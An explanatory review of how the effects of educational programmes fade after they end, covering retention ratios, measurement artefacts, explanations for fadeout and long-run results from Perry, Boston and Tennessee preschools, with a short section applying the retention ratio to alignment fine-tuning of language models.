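# Fadeout of intervention effects once support is withdrawn, in people and in trained AI models

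## What fadeout means and how it is measured

Many programmes that teach, treat or pay people produce a clear benefit while they run, but a few years after they stop the benefit is smaller and sometimes gone. Researchers call this fadeout. Much of the evidence comes from education, where trials have followed children for years after a programme ended. Any change made through a temporary effort could also fade, including a change to an AI model's behaviour if the model is later trained further.

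*Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last in the Long Run?* (Hagen, Rogde and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of fadeout in a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 301 preschool children, about five years old, whose vocabulary scores were in the lowest 35 per cent of those screened. Preschool teachers gave roughly half of them 90 language sessions over 30 weeks, reading stories aloud, discussing them, and directly teaching words, grammar and storytelling. The other half had preschool as usual. When the programme ended, the trained children were well ahead in expressive language, the language a child can produce. Seven months later they still had more than half of that lead. Four years later the two groups were practically level.

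Fadeout is the shrinking of the difference between treated and untreated groups after an intervention ends. It can happen without any child losing skills, and the Norwegian children in both groups surely had stronger language skills in fourth grade than in preschool. Some authors use the word only for effects that vanish altogether. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any diminishing effect. This broader definition is more useful because it allows a programme's effect to fade in part and persist in part.

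### From a trial to a ratio

Nobody can observe how a child who received a programme would have fared without it, so researchers estimate its effect with a randomised trial. They randomly choose which children, classrooms or schools get the programme, so the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. If the groups' averages later differ by more than chance would produce, the programme is the likely cause. In Norway, the researchers randomly assigned 75 classrooms to the programme and 75 to go without it.

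The measured effect also depends on what happens to the untreated group. If those children get good teaching elsewhere, the effect is smaller, even though the programme is no worse than before.

Tests use different points, so researchers convert the difference into an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, a pooled analysis of 87 trials, Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025) prefer the standard deviation of the untreated group, because a programme may alter the spread among the children it treats. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.5 means the average treated child outscores about 69 per cent of untreated children.

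Measuring fadeout requires estimating the effect at least twice. The end-of-treatment effect comes from tests given when the programme stops, and the follow-up effect comes from tests given months or years later. The retention ratio is the follow-up effect divided by the end-of-treatment effect. Watts and colleagues give the example of a programme that raises mathematics scores by 0.30 standard deviations at the end and 0.10 a year later, so a third of the effect persists and two thirds fades. The Norwegian effects were 0.839 at the end, 0.493 at seven months and 0.100 at four years, giving retention ratios of 59 per cent at seven months and 12 per cent at four years.

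The retention ratio is unreliable when the initial effect is small. A fall from 0.05 to 0.03 counts as 60 per cent retention, but in most trials neither figure would be distinguishable from zero.

### Catching up and falling back

Here is an invented example. Two programmes teach arithmetic to five-year-olds, and the test has a standard deviation of 10 points on both dates.

| Invented programme | Group | Score at the end | Score a year later |
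|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treated | 60 | 70 |
| A | Untreated | 54 | 68 |
| B | Treated | 60 | 56 |
| B | Untreated | 54 | 54 |

In programme A, the treated children gain 10 points in the year after the programme and the untreated children gain 14, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2. This is catch-up, which is fadeout caused by gains in the untreated group rather than losses in the treated group. In programme B, the untreated children's scores don't change and the treated children lose 4 points, so the gap again shrinks from 6 points to 2. In both programmes the effect size falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the retention ratio is one third, so a reader who has only the ratio cannot tell which of the two happened. To tell them apart, the reader needs each group's average on both dates, on a scale where a given score means the same thing each time.

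Where such averages exist for school programmes, they tend to look like programme A. Building Blocks is an American preschool mathematics curriculum that researchers tested in low-income schools in Buffalo and Boston. Wan, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Is Intervention Fadeout a Scaling Artefact?*, reanalysed the scores of 720 of its pupils. Between the end of preschool and the end of first grade the treated children rose by 1.78 points on the test's scale and the untreated children by 2.10, and the effect size dropped from 0.578 to 0.146. That is a retention ratio of 25 per cent. (For the same trial Bailey and colleagues put it at about 40 per cent, which is a warning against reading these ratios too finely.)

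*The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* (2025) describes a milder case, in which the effect fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Both groups improved, but the untreated group improved more. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise without help, and some may be due to extra support from schools that had learned which pupils were struggling. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, pooled 42 studies of pupils at risk of falling behind and found most support for the same pattern, in which treated pupils keep learning but more slowly than untreated pupils.

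The clearest parallel to Programme B is in memory experiments, where volunteers learn material they would never otherwise encounter and then forget it. An untreated group would not learn this material, so the fadeout cannot be due to that group catching up.

Fadeout on intelligence tests is harder to classify, because catch-up by other children looks like loss by the treated children. Bailey and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 23 evaluations in which IQ gains shrank mainly because the treated children's scores fell. But an IQ score ranks a child against others of the same age, so the score of a child who is still learning falls if the others learn faster.

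### Whether fadeout is an artefact of measurement

Several faults of measurement can shrink an effect on paper while the children's real advantage stays put, and some can hide a real decline.

The most obvious problem is that the tests change. A vocabulary test for five-year-olds is useless in fourth grade, so Hagen and colleagues had to switch to other tests of vocabulary and listening comprehension, and their last effect size is not based on quite the same measure as the first two. A narrow first test makes this worse. If a programme teaches shapes and the first test mostly covers shapes, the initial effect will be large and will seem to collapse on a general mathematics test a year later. Bailey and colleagues cite a large pooled analysis in which tests designed by the experimenters gave effects about twice as large as independent tests did. For this reason, Watts and colleagues use the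 term fadeout only when both tests measure the same skill.

An effect size can also shrink because the standard deviation grows, as Wan and colleagues show with a calculation. Suppose the treated children finish one unit of knowledge ahead, and knowledge has standard deviation σ, so the effect size is 1/σ. Over the next year both groups gain the same amount on average, but individual gains vary as much as the starting levels did and are unrelated to them. The variance doubles from σ² to 2σ², so the standard deviation becomes σ√2. The effect size is now 1/(σ√2), or 71 per cent of what it was, although the treated children are still one unit ahead. Cascio and Staiger raised this possibility in *Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions* (2012), and correcting for it removed about a fifth of the fadeout on the two tests they examined.

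The correction barely affects the Building Blocks results, because the spread of scores hardly changed over the two years. Wan and colleagues therefore looked for ways to stretch or squeeze the scale that would remove the fadeout while keeping the children in the same order. Most of the rescalings they tried left the fadeout in place, but one removed it, changing the effects from 0.578 and 0.146 to 0.147 and 0.198. This rescaling treats almost all differences among preschoolers' scores as meaningless, which makes the spread of scores about ten times wider in first grade than in preschool. Wan and colleagues do not rule it out, since test points have no natural unit. But it is hard to believe, because early scores predicted fifth-grade scores all along the range among the untreated children, which they should not do if the differences were meaningless.

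Drop-out can make an effect look smaller or larger than it is. If the weakest untreated children move away before the follow-up, the untreated average rises without any child improving, and the gap narrows. If the weakest treated children leave, an effect that has vanished can appear to have lasted. In the Norwegian study, 48 children had left by fourth grade, mostly because their families moved, and a statistical check found no pattern in who was missing.

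The choice of which programmes to follow up can also make effects appear to fade. Long follow-ups are expensive, and Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*, found that only about a third of 67 early-education studies tracked children past the end of the programme. Funders prefer programmes that looked good at first, and some of those looked good by luck. Suppose a programme has a true and permanent effect of 0.20, but one trial measures 0.35 by chance. If that trial gets the follow-up money and the luck does not repeat, the second measurement will be near 0.20, and the retention ratio will be about 57 per cent even though the effect has not faded. Consistent with this, Watts and colleagues found that studies with later follow-ups had started out with larger effects.

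But luck of this kind often does repeat. If the draw happened to put abler children in the treated group, they are still abler a year later. Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026), in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, worked out what this does to pooled estimates of persistence. Analysts usually plot the follow-up effect of each study against its end-of-treatment effect and take the slope of the line as an average rate of retention. Call the true slope β, the correlation between children's scores on the two dates ρ, the chance variance of each measured effect V (the same on both dates, for simplicity), and the variance of the true effects across programmes T. The estimated slope is then off by

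V(ρ − β) / (T + V)

Leaving the slope uncorrected is a common mistake that makes it too high, and fadeout look milder than it is, whenever ρ is larger than β. This is usually the case, because test scores a year apart correlate strongly while retention is modest. In data from 60 studies, the uncorrected slope was 43 per cent. Correction lowered it to 33 per cent assuming ρ is 0.5, and to 20 per cent at an extreme 0.9. Gilbert and Himmelsbach consider values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.6 defensible for these data, which give slopes from 43 down to 31 per cent.

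In a 2020 review, Bailey and colleagues considered whether fadeout could be an artefact and concluded that it is real, though its exact size and timing depend on how it is measured. Test-score effects in early education often halve within a year, which is too fast for changes in scale to explain. Fadeout also appears in employment and earnings, which are not measured by tests. It appears in studies of past programmes whose early and late outcomes had all been recorded before anyone analysed them, so no one could have selected only the successful programmes for follow-up. Effects also occasionally change sign, which rescaling does not readily explain. Drew Bailey contributed to several of the papers discussed here, but a separate team reached the same conclusion. Dietrichson and colleagues tested the measurement explanations against 677 effect sizes and found that they account for only a small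 part of the fading.

### The retention ratio for a trained model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model picks up language and knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous general collection. Midtraining is a smaller stage that uses selected or synthetic documents. *OctoThinker* (2025) points out that the term has no agreed definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a workable one, as the stage after pretraining that uses less data than pretraining and more than the stages that follow. Post-training comes next, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) lists two main methods for it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring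 procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

An alignment fine-tune is a short stage of training meant to give a model intended values or conduct. Other training may follow it, and may not reward the same behaviour. The retention ratio also applies here, as the share of the change in behaviour produced by the fine-tune that survives the later training. In another invented case, a model admits that it does not know the answer to 20 per cent of a set of unanswerable questions. After a fine-tune for honesty, it does so on 80 per cent, a change of 60 percentage points. Its developer then trains it on computer code, and the figure drops to 50 per cent, so half of the change seems to have survived.

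That holds only if a model without the honesty fine-tune would still be at 20 per cent after the code training. Suppose the developer gives such a copy the same code training and it rises to 35 per cent. The gap between the two models then shrinks from 60 points to 15, partly because the copy caught up, and the retention ratio is a quarter.

Fadeout is easier to measure in models than in children, because the untreated copy is the same model until the fine-tune. Researchers can also ask the same questions at every stage, and no model drops out of the study. Choosing what to follow up is still a problem, because a developer who tries ten fine-tunes and tracks only the most impressive one selects for luck, just as a funder of school trials does.

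## How fast the gains from school programmes shrink, and why

A single trial's result can be skewed by chance, so pooling many trials gives a better estimate of the speed of fadeout. Bailey and colleagues (2017) pooled 67 evaluations of early-education programmes published between 1960 and 2007. The average effect on cognitive tests was 0.23 standard deviations when the programmes ended, 0.10 within the next twelve months, and about 0.05 one to two years later. The retention ratio, measured against the effect at the end of the programmes, was therefore 43 per cent in the first year and roughly 22 per cent after that. The decline is geometric, meaning that the effect shrinks by about the same proportion in each period rather than by the same amount.

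These figures are rough because only about a third of the evaluations assigned children at random, and the later averages come from the minority that kept testing children after the programme stopped.

Better data now come from a database, built by Emma Hart, Drew Bailey, Tyler Watts and others, of randomised trials that tested the same children at the end of a programme and again at least six months later. The trials came from eight earlier pooled analyses, on subjects from phonics to the prevention of teenage drinking. In 2024 Hart, Bailey and colleagues used 86 of these trials, with 56,662 participants, to test whether social-emotional gains outlast cognitive ones (*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*). Watts and colleagues later used 87 programmes from the same database to look for features of a programme that predict how long its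 effects last. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

These are the average effects that Watts and colleagues report, with each one as a share of the effect at the end:

| Time since the programme ended | Average effect | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | – |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.07 | 23% |
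| 2 to 3 years | 0.08 | 27% |
| 3 to 4 years | 0.10 | 33% |
| More than 4 years | 0.14 | 47% |

The apparent recovery in effects after the second year is almost certainly an illusion, because the few studies that go on that long had larger effects to begin with. None of the average effects beyond two years is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Fitting a line to the effects, outcome by outcome, gives a better estimate. For follow-ups at 6 to 12 months, Watts and colleagues found this line:

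follow-up effect = 0.46 × end-of-treatment effect + 0.06

Because of the constant of 0.06, small effects seem to last better than large ones, even though the same equation applies to both. An effect of 0.60 at the end of a programme predicts 0.34 at follow-up, a retention ratio of 56 per cent, while an effect of 0.15 predicts 0.13, or 86 per cent. The constant could be real benefit that arrives by some route the first test did not pick up, or it could be peculiarities of individual studies that would not recur elsewhere. The slope is also uncertain, since the correction that Gilbert and Himmelsbach proposed could lower it.

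Less of the initial gain remains as more time passes after a programme ends. *Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading progress, cites a broad pooled analysis of cognitive and socioemotional programmes that found slopes of 45 per cent at 6 to 12 months and 18 per cent at one to two years.

### Whether anyone can predict which gains will last

Some researchers expect the youngest children to benefit longest. Others expect effects to last longer when programmes run longer, involve parents, or work on several skills at once. Watts and colleagues treated these theories as a forecasting problem. They asked whether, if two programmes both end with an effect of, say, 0.30, knowing anything else about them helps predict which will have the larger effect a year later.

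Follow-up effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.23. Accounting for the end-of-treatment effect cut this to 0.11. The researchers also tested twelve features, including the children's age, programme length, parental involvement and whether the programme added school time or only replaced ordinary lessons. Hardly any of them helped explain the remaining variation, and adding all twelve left the standard deviation at 0.12.

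Two of the twelve comparisons showed promising differences, but neither remains statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. The slope was 56 per cent for programmes aimed at older children and 33 per cent for early-childhood programmes. It was 49 per cent for programmes with a narrow focus and 15 per cent for those that targeted both cognitive and social-emotional skills. At one to two years, the age difference was reversed. Watts and colleagues also looked for exceptions to fadeout. Only 37 of the 199 effects that started above 0.20 had not shrunk within a year, and the researchers found no pattern among them.

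A subtler theory might still explain fadeout better. The twelve features do not include how well teachers carried out a programme, and only 5 per cent of the outcomes came from programmes that added school time, too few to show much. Still, the theories researchers usually offer for a disappointing follow-up are largely about features like the ones that failed to explain fadeout here.

The most popular theory of this kind is that social-emotional gains, such as better self-control or getting on with classmates, outlast gains on cognitive tests. It appeals to people because some programmes have produced benefits in adulthood after their effects on test scores had faded. The raw averages from Watts and colleagues seem to bear it out. The last column of this table is what the equation above predicts from the first effect alone, with no information about the type of programme:

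| Programmes | Effect at the end | Effect at 6 to 12 months | Retention ratio | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at social-emotional skills | 0.20 | 0.18 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Not aimed at them | 0.43 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.26 |
| For older children | 0.21 | 0.19 | 90% | 0.16 |
| Early-childhood | 0.42 | 0.24 | 57% | 0.25 |

The prediction comes close in every row, so most of the difference between retention ratios of 90 and 58 per cent comes from social-emotional programmes starting with smaller effects. Hart and colleagues tested this directly by comparing gains in social-emotional and cognitive skills while allowing for the size of the initial effect. The slopes were similar at 6 to 12 months. At one to two years both were lower and, if anything, cognitive gains held up better.

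Individual trials can run against the pooled result, because retention varies a good deal from study to study. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* concerns a preschool programme called REDI, whose gains in vocabulary and early literacy faded after the children started elementary school, while its social-emotional benefits lasted until the end of elementary school. Nobody has shown that programme designers can count on such a result by targeting social-emotional skills.

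Another theory divides skills by whether they have a ceiling. The reading researcher Scott Paris called a skill *constrained* if it has few elements and nearly everyone masters it, like knowing the alphabet. An *unconstrained* skill, such as vocabulary, keeps growing for life. On this view, gains in constrained skills should fade quickly, because children in the programme soon have nothing left to learn and the others catch up. Gains in unconstrained skills should last longer.

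Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, using the cognitive outcomes in the same database. Three coders classified 159 measures as constrained or unconstrained and left out those they could not agree on. Within 6 to 12 months, impacts on constrained skills fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a retention ratio of 61 per cent, and impacts on unconstrained skills fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a ratio of 50 per cent. In their regression the slope was 23 percentage points lower for unconstrained skills, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Most of that difference disappeared when they adjusted for the children's ages, so the two kinds of skill seem to fade at about the same rate.

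A year may be too short for this test. If children were reaching the ceiling on constrained skills, their scores should have bunched together, but Rosengarten and colleagues found no sign of bunching by the follow-up. The theory could still hold over a longer period, though the Norwegian trial offers little support for it. That programme taught vocabulary, the standard example of an unconstrained skill, and its effect had almost disappeared after four years.

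### Three explanations

If the type of programme matters so little, fadeout may be caused by what happens after the programme ends. Bailey and colleagues describe three ways an early gain could last, and each also suggests how the gain could be lost.

According to the *skill-building* explanation, children build harder skills on simpler ones. They use counting when they learn to add, and adding when they learn to multiply. The economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman built a formal model of this process. In their model, having a skill helps a child develop further skill later (self-productivity), and children who already have more skill gain more from the next round of teaching (dynamic complementarity). If both effects are strong, the gap between treated and untreated children should hold steady or widen, even in mediocre schools, but for most programmes it shrinks.

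Bailey and colleagues keep the explanation but narrow its scope. They argue that a programme will have lasting effects through skill-building only if it targets a "trifecta" skill, meaning one that teaching can improve, that later success depends on, and that the children would be unlikely to acquire without the programme. General intelligence matters a great deal in later life, but programmes rarely raise it. The answers to a particular test are easy to teach but of little use afterwards. Counting and letter knowledge are teachable and important, but nearly all children pick them up soon after starting school anyway. Between kindergarten and first grade, American children gain more than a standard deviation in reading and mathematics with no special help.

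The short list of skills that might meet all three conditions includes fractions and algebra, advanced literacy, vocational skills, and some beliefs and motivations. Almost no skills qualify for preschoolers in ordinary circumstances. Bailey and colleagues accept that such a skill could exist, but they could not think of a concrete example. More skills qualify for children in severe deprivation, who might not develop normally without help. Abecedarian, an American programme for very disadvantaged families, did raise IQ scores well beyond the age of eight, but it took five years of full-day, year-round care.

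The trifecta idea can be used to explain too much, because after a gain has faded, one can usually find a condition that the skill failed to meet. To be useful, the idea has to predict which gains will last, and so far it has done this poorly. One of the more promising candidates for a lasting gain was a set of short essays pupils wrote about values that mattered to them. In the original study, the essays raised the grades of low-performing African American pupils for two years, but several larger attempts to repeat the result found no consistent effect.

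Under the *foot-in-the-door* explanation, a temporary boost in skill can have a lasting effect if it comes at a moment when it gets a young person into something valuable or past something dangerous. A student who crams for a college entrance exam may forget the material within months and still attend a better college. In one American experiment, text messages explained how to renew an application for student aid, a skill with no other use. The messages cost about $5 per student and raised the share of community-college students who stayed enrolled into the spring of their second year by 14 percentage points.

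If this explanation is right, test-score gains can disappear while treated and untreated children still differ in where they end up. There is some evidence of such differences after early education. Across the studies Bailey and colleagues pooled, about 22 per cent of treated children entered special education, compared with 31 per cent of untreated children, and 25 per cent repeated a grade, compared with 35 per cent. Avoiding special education or a repeated grade could lead to later benefits, though special education may help some of the children who receive it.

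It is often hard to tell whether a programme's later benefits come from the skills it taught or the opportunities it opened. Chicago's schools doubled algebra lessons for ninth-graders who had scored below a cutoff on a mathematics test. Pupils just below the cutoff were 12 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school within five years than those just above it. Learning more algebra could have helped them directly, or passing a crucial course could have kept them on track to graduate. The extra lessons raised their later verbal scores more than their mathematics scores, which suggests that better algebra skills were not the only cause.

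Gains also shrink quickly when they depend on one opportunity leading to another. In an invented example, a programme raises a child's chance of entering an advanced class by 20 percentage points, and the class raises the chance of going to college by 20 points. The programme then adds only 4 points to the chance of college. If the class has a fixed number of places, each child who gets in keeps another one out, so a programme that works in a small trial may do much less when everyone receives it.

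The *sustaining-environments* explanation attributes fadeout mainly to the schools children attend after preschool. On this view, a good preschool gives children an early advantage, which lasts only if later schools build on it. Many people in education find this the most natural explanation, and it seems to imply that improving those schools would reduce fadeout.

Its prediction needs careful stating. Write a child's later skill as

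skill = *a* + *b* × programme + *c* × good school + *d* × programme × good school

where "programme" and "good school" are each 1 for a child who had them and 0 otherwise. Among children in ordinary schools, those who had the programme are ahead by *b*. Among children in good schools they are ahead by *b* + *d*. The explanation therefore requires *d* to be positive, so that good schools do more for children who had the programme than for those who did not. Nobody doubts that good schools help children in general, but that is a statement about *c*, and *c* has no bearing on the gap.

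Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson found in 2019 that the benefits of Head Start, the American public preschool programme for poor families, lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) call this the strongest example of good later schooling sustaining early gains, but they also describe contrary evidence from an experiment by Pedro Carneiro and colleagues, in which pupils were randomly assigned to classrooms in each year of elementary school. The benefit of an effective teacher faded just as much among pupils whose next teacher was also effective.

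Deliberate attempts to add a sustaining environment have had little success. The Abecedarian researchers randomly chose half of their treated children for three more years of help at home and school, and saw no effect on IQ. In Buffalo and Boston, some schools that had used the Building Blocks mathematics curriculum in preschool also trained their kindergarten and first-grade teachers to build on it. Their pupils did somewhat better in mathematics at the end of first grade. But no school had the teacher training without the preschool curriculum, so the training might have helped any class just as much, and the trial cannot distinguish *d* from *c*.

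### The preschool mathematics trials

The closest look so far at how later learning affects fadeout also involves Building Blocks. The curriculum takes preschoolers through each topic in a planned sequence, for example from reciting numbers to using counting to solve a problem. Teachers receive substantial training and teach much of it in small groups. Four large trials have tested the curriculum, one in both Buffalo and Boston and the others in Tennessee, San Diego and New York City.

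Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics*, combined data on 3,381 children in 166 schools. The original researchers had grouped similar schools into blocks and randomly chosen which schools in each block would get the new mathematics curriculum. Watts and colleagues treated each of the 41 usable blocks, which had about four schools each, as a separate small experiment. They compared treated and untreated children at the end of preschool and again at the end of kindergarten. The untreated children had also attended preschool, but without the new curriculum.

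The average effect was 0.26 at the end of preschool and 0.10 a year later, so 38 per cent of it remained. The later effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Initial effects differed widely between sites, averaging 0.67 in Buffalo and zero in New York.

This variation helps show whether effects fade by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. For example, a reading programme might have an effect of 0.50 in one town, falling to 0.25 a year later, and an initial effect of only 0.20 in another town. Losing the same amount would take the second town's effect to −0.05 after a year, meaning the programme had set its children back, while losing the same proportion would take it to 0.10. The mathematics trials fit the proportional pattern. The slope was 0.40 and the constant was close to zero, so the predicted effect a year later was about zero for a block with no effect at the end of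 preschool.

Some blocks had negative initial effects, meaning that the children with the new curriculum came out behind. These effects also shrank towards zero. This fits the idea that a child's home, abilities and wider circumstances, which a year of preschool mathematics does not change, gradually pull the child back towards the path he or she was already on. It is harder to explain if fadeout is the waste of a good start.

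The result is mixed for the skill-building explanation. Larger initial gains did lead to larger later gains, as the explanation predicts, but the slope of 0.40 is far below the 1 or more that a strong version of "skill begets skill" would need.

Watts and colleagues then calculated how much mathematics the children in each block learned during kindergarten, to see whether later learning affected how well the gains lasted. The effect lasted less well where kindergarten children learned more, the opposite of what we would expect if sustaining environments preserve gains. Among blocks with the same initial effect, one extra standard deviation of learning by the untreated children went with a follow-up effect 0.53 lower. A more realistic difference, an extra fifth of a standard deviation, was enough to cancel the average remaining effect of 0.10.

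Part of this result is plain arithmetic. Leaving aside small differences in how the scores are scaled,

follow-up effect = initial effect + treated children's gain − untreated children's gain

so anything that raises only the untreated children's gain must lower the follow-up effect. The informative part is how the treated children fared in the same places. A coefficient of −0.53 implies that where untreated children learned one unit more, treated children learned only about half a unit more. For the sustaining-environments explanation to be right, they would have had to learn more than one.

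Chance also pushes the estimate down. A block had about 70 children at the follow-up, roughly half of them untreated. If the untreated children happened to do well on the second test, their gain looks larger and the effect looks smaller, even if the kindergartens were no different. The average gain of both groups together is a fairer measure, because the bias from chance in one group roughly offsets the bias from chance in the other. With that measure, the coefficient was −0.45, with a standard error of 0.24. This is just short of conventional significance, so it does not establish that better kindergartens speed up fadeout. But the plausible range, about −0.92 to 0.02, includes almost no positive values, and the sustaining-environments explanation predicts a positive relation.

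The data have other flaws. Some schools in Buffalo and Boston switched groups after the random assignment, and the first round of testing ran late in San Diego and New York. The slope of 0.40 stayed positive, between 0.28 and 0.54, when each site was left out in turn. But even that slope becomes statistically insignificant under a stricter adjustment for the blocks coming from only five sites. Nobody assigned children to kindergartens with faster or slower learning, so places with faster learning may have differed in other ways too.

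Even so, the finding points to a problem with the usual argument for sustaining environments. A good kindergarten also teaches untreated children, who have more of the basic material left to learn and so may gain more from it than treated children, in which case *d* is negative. Teachers may even intend this, since few people want a kindergarten class that caters to its most advanced pupils. Bailey, Watts and Hart therefore suggest that early gains may last longer where later schooling is worse.

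Preventing fadeout would be a bad reason to make schooling worse. Better teaching that helps the untreated children more than the treated ones still leaves both groups ahead of where they would have been. In their 2026 article, Bailey and colleagues reject some educators' view that catch-up is good news. If the two groups are level, the treated children have only the skills they would have had without the programme, and both groups may still be well behind better-off children elsewhere.

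### The best reply for sustaining environments

A defender of the explanation can answer that Watts and colleagues measured the wrong thing, because how much a class learns on average is a poor guide to whether the lessons suited the children who were ahead. American kindergarten teachers spend much of the year on mathematics that many of their pupils already know. A warm, well-run classroom of that kind could produce excellent average gains and still offer nothing new to a child who had Building Blocks the year before. Sustaining the gain would take teaching that starts from what each child already knows, and these five sites may have had very little of it. Watts and colleagues accept that classrooms with such teaching might preserve the gains.

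The best support for this reply comes from the work of Dietrichson's team on pupils at risk of falling behind. Dietrichson, in *Explaining Fade-Out and Persistence of Intervention Effects*, describes how they set rival explanations against one another by working out what each predicts. If pupils forget what they learned, for example, their scores should fall on test questions they have already seen. The team found evidence against forgetting. Two explanations came through best. One is that treated pupils are unable to build on what they learned. The other is that parents and schools give them less help afterwards, perhaps because they no longer seem to need it. Dietrichson and colleagues could not say how much each contributes, but both concern what happens to children after a programme, which is where the sustaining-environments explanation says to look. (On forgetting the evidence conflicts: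 an earlier study at some of the Building Blocks sites found that treated children forgot more than untreated children did.)

Some results from Building Blocks itself count against the reply. More advanced lessons in kindergarten did not explain differences in how long the gains lasted. Bailey and colleagues also describe a comparison between treated children and untreated children with similar scores at the end of preschool. The untreated children learned more over the following year, by a margin almost as large as the fadeout itself. If repetitive lessons were holding back everyone at that level, both groups should have slowed down equally. Presumably the untreated children had reached that level through lasting advantages, at home or in ability, that kept helping them learn.

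This comparison shows that dull lessons cannot be the main cause of fadeout in existing kindergartens. It doesn't show that lessons designed for the treated children would fail, since hardly any of them got such lessons. Rosengarten and colleagues report that preschool gains in Boston were more likely to last in kindergartens that spent more time on unconstrained skills, but that evidence is correlational. Settling the matter would require randomly assigning children to get the programme, the tailored teaching, both or neither.

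The reply is strongest when a programme reaches nearly everyone. In a typical trial, each kindergarten class has only a few treated children, so the teacher has little reason to change the lessons for them. If most of the class has had the programme, the teacher can move everyone on to harder material. Results from North Carolina hint that this can work. As the state expanded two early-childhood programmes county by county, third-graders scored higher where spending had been higher, and the advantage lasted into fifth grade. Bailey and colleagues caution that these data cannot separate the effect of attending preschool from the effect of having better-prepared classmates. However, a trial that scatters its treated children across dozens of schools would not detect a sustaining environment made of better-prepared classmates, because it never creates one.

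## Long-run outcomes of the Perry, Boston and Tennessee preschools

A programme may have lasting effects even after the gap in test scores between treated and untreated children closes. In most trials, researchers cannot check for these effects because they stop collecting data within a few years. Three American preschool programmes allow at least a partial check, since each assigned places at random and researchers followed the children for much longer. In Perry, a tiny experiment begun in the 1960s, an early gain in IQ disappeared, but the treated children did better as adults. In Boston, preschool had no detectable effect on school test scores, yet more of the children who attended went on to college. In Tennessee, early gains vanished and the treated children then fell behind the untreated ones.

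### Perry Preschool

The High/Scope Perry Preschool Project offered an intensive programme to severely disadvantaged African American children, who had few stimulating alternatives. Researchers randomly assigned children to the programme or to a comparison group. The experiment was very small, with published analyses using between 60 and 120 participants.

Perry's main aim was to raise IQ, and at first it did. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, pooled 29 programmes with results from both childhood and adulthood. Perry had the largest average effect at the end of treatment. By third grade, the IQ difference between the Perry children and the control group was about zero.

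Perry is famous because, as adults, the treated participants had more schooling, earned more and committed less crime than the control group. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, put the difference in high school graduation rates at 16.5 percentage points, using counts from a follow-up at age 40. Much of the programme's estimated value to the public comes from lower crime among the treated men.

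These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The graduation difference has a standard error of 8.4 points, so the plausible range runs from about zero to 33 points. The researchers also did not strictly follow the random assignment, so the groups may have differed at the start by more than chance. The economist James Heckman and colleagues accounted for this in a reanalysis and still found lasting benefits for both sexes.

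Michael Anderson was more sceptical because researchers had tested so many outcomes in Perry and two similar projects that some were bound to look impressive by luck. After correcting for this, he found lasting benefits for girls but none for boys. The evidence for lower crime among the men was weak, and other early-childhood experiments showed little sign of the same effect.

### Boston's lottery

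Boston's public preschool was an ordinary city service, open to four-year-olds whatever their parents' income. When a school had more applicants than places, the city broke ties with random numbers. Of the 8,786 children who first applied between 1997 and 2003, 4,215 had a random number that could decide whether they got a place. Gray-Lobe and colleagues compared the winners with the losers, using college records that covered about 99 per cent of them.

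Some lottery winners never enrolled, so comparing winners with losers understates the effect of attending. Winning raised the chance of attending by 64.5 percentage points and the chance of starting college on time by 5.4 points. If winning affects college only by getting children into preschool, the effect of attending is 5.4 / 0.645, or roughly 8 points (8.3 before rounding).

| Outcome in Boston | Rate among lottery losers | Effect of attending (points) | Standard error |
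|---|---|---|---|
| Started college on time | 46% | +8.3 | 3.0 |
| Ever started college | 65% | +5.4 | 2.9 |
| Ever finished college | 33% | +5.2 | 3.4 |
| Graduated from high school | 64% | +6.0 | 3.0 |
| Took the SAT, a college entrance test | 69% | +8.5 | 3.4 |

The estimated effects on ever starting and ever finishing college are less than about twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

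The study found no comparable effect on state test scores in grades 3 to 10. Across those grades, attending preschool changed mathematics scores by 0.005 standard deviations and English scores by 0.029. The sample was large enough to rule out gains above 0.12 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in English.

The evidence for Boston's often-cited pattern, in which an effect faded and then came back, comes from two different groups of children. Nobody tested the children in the long-run study during preschool. Later intakes showed early gains that had gone by third grade, but they attended after the city had expanded the programme and tried to improve its quality.

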